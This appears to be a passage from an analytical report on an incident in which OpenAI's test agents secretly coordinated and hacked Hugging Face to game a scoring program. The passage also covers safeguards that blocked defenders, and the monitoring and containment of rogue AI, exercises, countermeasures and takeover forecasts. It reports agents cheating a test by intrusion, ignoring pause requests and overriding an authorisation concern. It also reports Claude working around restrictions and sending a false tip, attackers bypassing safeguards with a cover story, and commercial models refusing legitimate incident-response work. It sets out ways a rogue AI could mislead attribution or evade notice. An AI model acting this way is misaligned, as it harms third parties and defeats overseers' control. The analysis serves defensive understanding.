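The defenders were also lucky, because the attack had lost much of its force before Hugging Face stopped it. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, but they couldn't find out why. The recovered actions fell from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday.

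The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. They also downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. They left its public models and software packages alone, probably more because their aims were narrow than because of the defence. By the end they had permission to change the company's source code, and an attacker that wanted to spread could have used that permission.

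### The work that commercial models refused

After Hugging Face found the intrusion, it had to work out which passwords and keys the attacking agents had stolen so that it could replace them. At one minute per action, a person would need 293 hours to read the 17,600 recorded actions, and a team of ten would need nearly four working days. Hugging Face's own AI agents did the analysis in hours. They also decoded material that the attackers had scrambled. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and replacing only those would have left the attackers able to use the rest.

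Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models that run on their developers' computers. This required sending the models large quantities of real attack commands, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face's first account didn't name the models, but noze identifies them as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The company switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen passwords in the logs outside the company.

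The attackers faced no such obstacle. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident, it explained that it had made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the filters its customers face, to measure the models' full ability. So this is a recorded case of rules hindering a defender and not its attacker. But the rules were company policies rather than laws, and Hugging Face could legally avoid them by changing models.

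The effect of the refusals is harder to estimate, because Hugging Face gives no figure for the time it lost. Once it had switched to GLM-5.2, its remaining disadvantage was roughly the difference in ability between that model and the ones that had refused. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It was evidently good enough to read logs, but it might not have been for a harder job, such as predicting where the agents would go next, which the small defensive model failed to do in the laboratory tests.

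Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was harsher, telling Forlini that defenders in the middle of an attack can't have tools that refuse to examine the evidence. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has a commercial reason to prefer them. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, took the case as proof that America gains nothing by limiting its models on tasks that Chinese models will do.

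Sacks's argument leaves out safeguards on the attacking models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models can be more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during this test when they run with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Hugging Face might never have needed help if OpenAI had used those safeguards in July. With tens of thousands of agents running, a few might still have tried to break in, but they would have been far less likely to assemble a large group.

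Telkom University's *AI Safety Regulations in the U.S. Could Give Hackers an Edge* (2026) points out that safeguards restrict attackers and defenders equally only if both use models with the same safeguards and nobody gets round them. Further rules could have made Hugging Face's position worse. Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) notes that a ban on Chinese models would have taken away GLM-5.2 and left the company with the models that had refused. This is slightly overstated, because there are also American open-weight models, though they are further behind.

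### What the agents wanted

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents wanted a passing score. Many had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the flaw in their program. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents had worked out the hidden text another way, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. Hugging Face had assumed that they broke in to steal the answers, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained the text,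 so they could have passed without the break-in by submitting what they already had.

Like Vishal Misra, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey rejects the word "rogue" for the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face hack. He says in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agents did what OpenAI asked, but by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it describes behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, because hacking another company was never an acceptable way to finish the task. The agents' recorded reasoning supports Hobbhahn on this point. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company, probably without authorisation, and treated its goal as a reason to continue.

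More importantly here, Woodward is right that although these agents were outside OpenAI's control for days, their aim came from a test that OpenAI had set. They weren't trying to survive, and some deliberately ruined their own chances in the test to gather information for the others. The incident is therefore decent evidence about how AI attackers break in and how defenders respond, but poor evidence about how long an AI could last if it were trying to stay free.

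### How the four limits held up

The agents weren't well hidden, but the need for secrecy hardly restrained them. A monitoring tool at OpenAI had raised an alert about earlier agents on 27 June, but staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided that the test could continue. The later agents reached the internet on 8 July. An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests 11 days later, and the company didn't connect the agents with Hugging Face until 20 July. People at both companies had seen signs of the agents but hadn't understood what they meant, which gave the agents much the same freedom as hiding would have. Defenders can fix this weakness. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads models' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

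The attack did not test whether a shortage of money and computing power would limit a rogue AI, because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense. Researchers from METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of computing credits to study the records, which gives some idea of what an escaped AI would have to pay for a similar operation. The agents did take over one outside machine, belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base for the attack. But that machine only passed on commands, while the models themselves kept running on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could switch them off.

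The attacker's lack of allies was the limit that weakened most. By the Saturday afternoon, 533 agents had been using the shared messages for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Coordinators assigned work to hundreds of others. One agent stopped because it judged the attack unauthorised, then resumed after another agent told it to go ahead. But agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Those few give defenders some reason to hope for informers among an attacker's copies, particularly if developers give such agents an easy way to alert a person.

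The agents never tried to recruit people. One suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but another rejected the idea. The incident shows how quickly AI agents can ally with similar agents, but not whether they could find a person to hold a bank account for them.

The agents' dependence on other people's infrastructure still limited them once people used it to stop them. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems, and they carried on inside OpenAI's network for another six days. OpenAI ended the whole operation by stopping the tests, shutting down the research model and related versions over the following days, and locking away their weights. Neither company could have ended it if the agents had been running on stolen or scattered machines.

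### When a provider can cut off the attacker

In an earlier case, the provider also stopped the attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded against a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. Because people directed the attacks, this was a case of misuse rather than of a rogue AI. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts it found and warned the victims.

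The attackers had got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Safeguards stopped Hugging Face's staff, who really were defending a network. The cases are eight months apart and involve different models, but they suggest that safeguards that judge people by what they type may stop honest defenders more reliably than they stop attackers who lie convincingly.

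Closing an attacker's account stops the attack only if the attacker has no other model to use. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes one person who spent about seven weeks attacking nine Mexican government targets with the help of two AI platforms. If one provider had noticed and closed the account, the attacker could have continued with the other. Providers cannot stop an attacker from using an open-weight model on the attacker's own machine.

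Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that US government agencies run. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Police marked the tip as spam. They later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

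So a single web form took longer to come to light than an attack by 700 much stronger agents. Small actions are easy to miss, and a rogue AI could exploit this by moving slowly, though it would need a great many small actions to acquire anything useful.

### How far behind the defenders' models are

A defender who has to rely on open-weight models lags by as much as those models trail the best ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

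If effective ability grows tenfold a year, as the toy contest model assumed, a three-month lag is a 1.8-fold capability gap and a seven-month lag is a 3.8-fold gap. Both are far below the 200-fold gap that would be decisive for a fugitive AI with a hundredth of the defenders' resources. But a small company fighting alone, as Hugging Face was, can't count on having a hundred times its attacker's resources. The July agents had access to a leading AI company's computers, and a 3.8-fold gap could easily be decisive against an attacker like that.

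Raschka's figure also understates how far defenders lag behind a model that escapes before its release. The public couldn't use the model that drove the July attack. If a company's internal models are three months ahead of its public ones, a defender whose model is three months behind the public ones is six months behind an escaped internal model.

The same lag holds back attackers who use open-weight models, and those who use closed models don't necessarily have the best ones. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers notable misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of people illicitly copying a model's abilities, none of it involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model families. The report can include only attackers whom Anthropic caught, so it may leave out the most skilful.

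That protection is temporary. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its July agents soon. If the lag Epoch AI found stays the same, by about February 2027 people will be able to download models as good at hacking as the best public models of July 2026. Anyone with enough chips could then run a similar crowd of agents, and no provider could shut it down. Defenders should have better closed models by then, but these will help only if defenders can get permission to use them.

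### Early access and the speed of repairs

AI companies try to keep defenders ahead by giving them strong models first. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic let selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, use its Mythos Preview model to search for flaws in important software. OpenAI had started a programme for defenders in February, described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By June, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) had reported that the leading companies were converging on selective access. That month Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model to the public, with safeguards against hacking, so the Glasswing partners had a head start of about two months.

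Mythos Preview found software flaws much faster than people could fix them. When Anthropic announced the project, it said that maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. Many maintainers had only just heard about them, so the figure was bound to rise. Mozilla did far better. It used Mythos to find more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser, as Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* reports, and fixed them in a single update. But Mozilla has paid engineers and a browser that updates itself. A volunteer who maintains a small program has neither, and a hospital may take months to install an available fix.

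A head start helps defenders only if repairs reach people's machines before attackers get a similar model. Two months of private access plus a lag of six to seven months gives defenders perhaps eight or nine months before anyone can download an equivalent. That is plenty of time for repairs to reach Firefox users, but possibly not enough for them to reach the hospital's machines.

Even a leading AI company can be slow to patch known flaws. On 19 July the agents inside OpenAI's network gained further control through a publicly known Linux flaw that OpenAI hadn't patched on that machine. The agents' discoveries did lead to some repairs. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that by 28 July the makers of Artifactory had listed eight flaws in their release notes that they credited to OpenAI staff. It also quotes Hugging Face's lesson from the attack, that ordinary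 weaknesses do more harm when attackers work at machine speed. An AI can try so many routes so quickly that it soon finds an old configuration error that a human intruder might never have reached.

Early access can at best bring defenders level with a model that escapes from its developer, because the developer always has the model before they do. It also helps only those in the programme, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the attack.

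Governments can also take access away. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get round Fable's safeguards on hacking. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Until the models returned on 1 July, after almost three weeks, defenders who had relied on them had to use something weaker, while attackers with open-weight models were unaffected. The government reasonably wanted to keep a dangerous tool from attackers, but it had no quick way to block only them. A June executive order also provides for the government to preview powerful new models before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. That should help the government's own defenders, but it doesn't directly help a company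 like Hugging Face.

### What incident responders can use now

Defenders have better access to commercial models than they had in July. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme within days of disclosing the incident. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes model safeguards for security professionals who qualify. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, from around October, warns that the safeguards may still interrupt users outside the programme who try to analyse malicious software. A later version, *Real-time cyber safeguards*, lists a "Defense Access" tier that explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis. Companies and independent researchers can apply for the tier, which includes Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November.

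A verified defender should therefore be able to get the help that Hugging Face couldn't. But defenders have to apply, and they should do so before an attack. Hugging Face's advice to keep an open-weight model ready still makes sense as a backup, and it needn't be very expensive. One reader of its disclosure said that GLM-5.2 runs well enough for this work on four small desktop AI computers.

Verification also requires an attacker to fake an identity. Claude's safeguards in 2025 depended on the story a user told, which a capable AI can make convincing. A verification programme can check whether the applicant is a real organisation with a network to defend, and a rogue AI has no lawful identity to offer. Its easiest way round the check would be to steal an account that has already passed. The July agents found 14 working login tokens on the open internet within days, so providers will also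 need to watch how verified customers behave.

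## Crisis exercises and expert forecasts

After Hugging Face shut out its attackers, OpenAI took another week to realise that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. A RAND exercise in 2025 had already put officials in a similar situation, but with a far worse attack. Smith and colleagues ran four two-hour sessions, starting that spring, in which players took the roles of the department heads who advise the American President in a crisis.

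Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven from the most senior level, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth session, so the first three sessions mainly show how analysts expect a government to behave.

### Choosing a response before knowing the attacker

The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks were happening worldwide. Nobody told them who was responsible. All four groups tried to work it out, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the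 AI spread.

A rogue AI could exploit this by leaving clues that point to China. It would then still benefit from secrecy after everybody knew about the attack, and the defenders might make an enemy of a country whose help they need.

Players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect datacentres and strengthening defences around military communications. But when they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive action.

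The second half of each session was set a week later. Players learned that AI agents with no known motive had carried out the attack, were spreading through the world's computer systems and had begun taking over factories. Every group wanted to strike back, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one datacentre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also wanted international cooperation that included China, which would be hard to arrange from scratch in a few days.

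The players needed cooperation from companies as well as countries, because private firms own most of the machines they wanted to switch off. The government would also have to ask network owners what the AI was doing, and one group realised that the AI might have compromised the communications needed to ask them.

Players discussed the law less than one might expect. They wanted rules of engagement for fighting an AI, and two groups discussed the civil-rights problems of building shutdown switches into products, but Smith and colleagues don't report that anyone ruled out an action because it was illegal. This is only weak evidence that the law would hardly slow a real government. The players just made recommendations to an imaginary President, so there were no company lawyers to refuse an order and no courts to block one. The exercise therefore gives no estimate of the restraint cost.

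### What the designers decided in advance

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. But the designers had chosen how widely the agents would spread, and had deliberately emphasised loss of control. They told players to assume that technology and its weaknesses were much as they were in 2025, and let investigators identify the attacker within a week. That was slightly optimistic, since OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents.

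The players thought they lacked a quick way to identify the attacker, knowledge of which machines to switch off, and plans already agreed with companies and other governments. In every session, some players also argued that defending against such attacks would take defensive AI. The scenario included none for them to use, and it didn't specify how capable the agents were compared with American AI. The sessions therefore can't show how the outcome would change with the capability gap.

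More officials have since taken part in similar exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a Cabinet. RAND plans to rerun its scenario with better tools for the players, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. Comparing the reruns with the original sessions could show which preparations change people's decisions.

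Participants would still be responding to a script. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise by an American think tank in which members of Congress played Washington during a Taiwan crisis, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing. The agent represented a state, but a similar agent could play a rogue AI and respond to what the defenders do.

### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts: the electromagnetic pulse that some players suggested, an internet shutdown and the release of specialised AI tools. Vermeer, who also co-wrote the AIvan paper, considered only measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. In the paper's scenario, the AI is spreading across the world, threatens an imminent catastrophe and may be able to run without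 human maintainers. It has therefore already escaped most of the four limits.

A nuclear explosion in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse could put 500 volts through a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse's electric field to a tenth, and many datacentres may give similar protection. A single explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover.

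Nobody can know how many computers this would disable without trying it. It would probably badly damage the power grids that hospitals and the defenders' own AI depend on. An American president could order the launches within minutes, but they would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and persuading those powers otherwise could take much longer. Vermeer doubts the option is viable, and would prefer to cut the power to particular datacentres if defenders knew which ones the AI was using.

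Defenders could attack the internet in three ways. The first is to make the largest network providers stop announcing which addresses they can reach, which would leave most of the internet unreachable. Many of those providers are outside the United States, so the US government would need their cooperation or that of their governments.

The second is to shut down the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. This is the more practical target because twelve organisations run these servers, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. People would find that much harder, so the shutdown might hurt the defenders more than the AI.

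The third is to disconnect the physical network. Disabling 10 to 20 major exchanges and some important undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would carry some of the rest. Any of these methods could cause banks, emergency services and industrial control systems to fail. The shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

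The specialised AI tools come in two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it. Both would do less direct damage than the other options, but they could escape control themselves. Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work, though still highly speculative.

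A hunter would have the defenders' usual advantage in computing power, but the restrictions that keep it under human control might make it too weak to win. In the toy contest model, this depends heavily on timing. Suppose the restrictions reduce the hunter's strength by 80%. If the rogue AI has 1% of the defenders' resources and hiding leaves it with a quarter of its strength, the decisive gap is 80. If it has grown to 10% of their resources and no longer needs to hide, the decisive gap is only 2.

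A government acting lawfully would also need permission to run the hunter on other people's machines in every country the AI had reached, and it could hardly get that permission during a crisis. Vermeer concludes that governments should agree on plans beforehand, which would also make smaller, local measures possible.

### How faster AI research could widen the gap

How soon governments need these plans depends on how fast AI improves. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before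 2028.

Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI has improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. If both figures are right, AI's contribution makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The Chinese news site ifeng reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR also concluded that growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence for this.

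The forecasters have changed their minds quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. At the time, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

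Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most draw on METR's estimate or on what AI companies report about themselves, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Faster progress makes a lead of a few months more important. If progress were twice as fast, a three-month lead in the toy model would produce a 3.2-fold gap instead of a 1.8-fold one. That could be decisive for an AI with a leading company's datacentres. A fugitive AI on rented servers that needs a 200-fold gap could gain it in three months only if progress were about nine times as fast as in the model. The forecast is therefore more immediately worrying for an AI inside a leading company than for the fugitive.

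A forecast of when the first superhuman researcher will arrive covers only the best AI's ability, not how far behind it the defenders will be.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019, worries about an AI that starts inside a leading company. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the American military. He puts the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

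In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano said he thought the risk of AI takeover in the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies took no precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within the year at about one in three at the current pace. Christiano had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

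*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's scenario. In it, a group of agents inside an AI company takes control of the company and copies itself to computers outside. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the government. These agents skip the fugitive stage because they start with a leading company's computers.

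The warning is consistent with the strategy-stealing assumption, which Christiano never expected to hold if people failed to align their AI. He now thinks no single current approach gives people a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence.

Christiano's percentages don't show how much he expects the capability gap to matter. Suppose the takeover risk at full speed is 15% in the first year, and all of it comes from superintelligence. Then just under half the cases in which superintelligence arrives would lead to a takeover within the year. In the rest, the AI might be well-behaved, defenders might beat it, or the takeover might come later.

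We can't quickly check such a forecast against events either. A year without a takeover is 90% likely if the annual risk is 10%, and 99% likely if it is 1%, so it would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. If companies slowed down because of the warning, a year without a takeover would be even weaker evidence about the risk at full speed.

### The question that surveys leave out

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a larger survey on a related subject, AI's effects over the next 20 years. The panel of experts and successful forecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026, expected greater effects than they had nine months earlier.

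The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, came closer to addressing the capability gap. In its questionnaire for *AI and the Next Global Order*, it asks whether only two or three actors or dozens will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. The answer affects how many defenders could have a model that rivals the attacker's. According to CFR's *How experts think AI will change the global balance of power*, more than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make global AI governance more coherent. That supports Joe Carlsmith's hope that societies will respond to warnings, though it doesn't show whether they would respond in time.

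Nobody seems to have published a survey on how large a lead a rogue AI would need to win. Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson's disagreement about a six-month lag comes closest to an answer, but neither gave a figure for an escaped model on rented servers.
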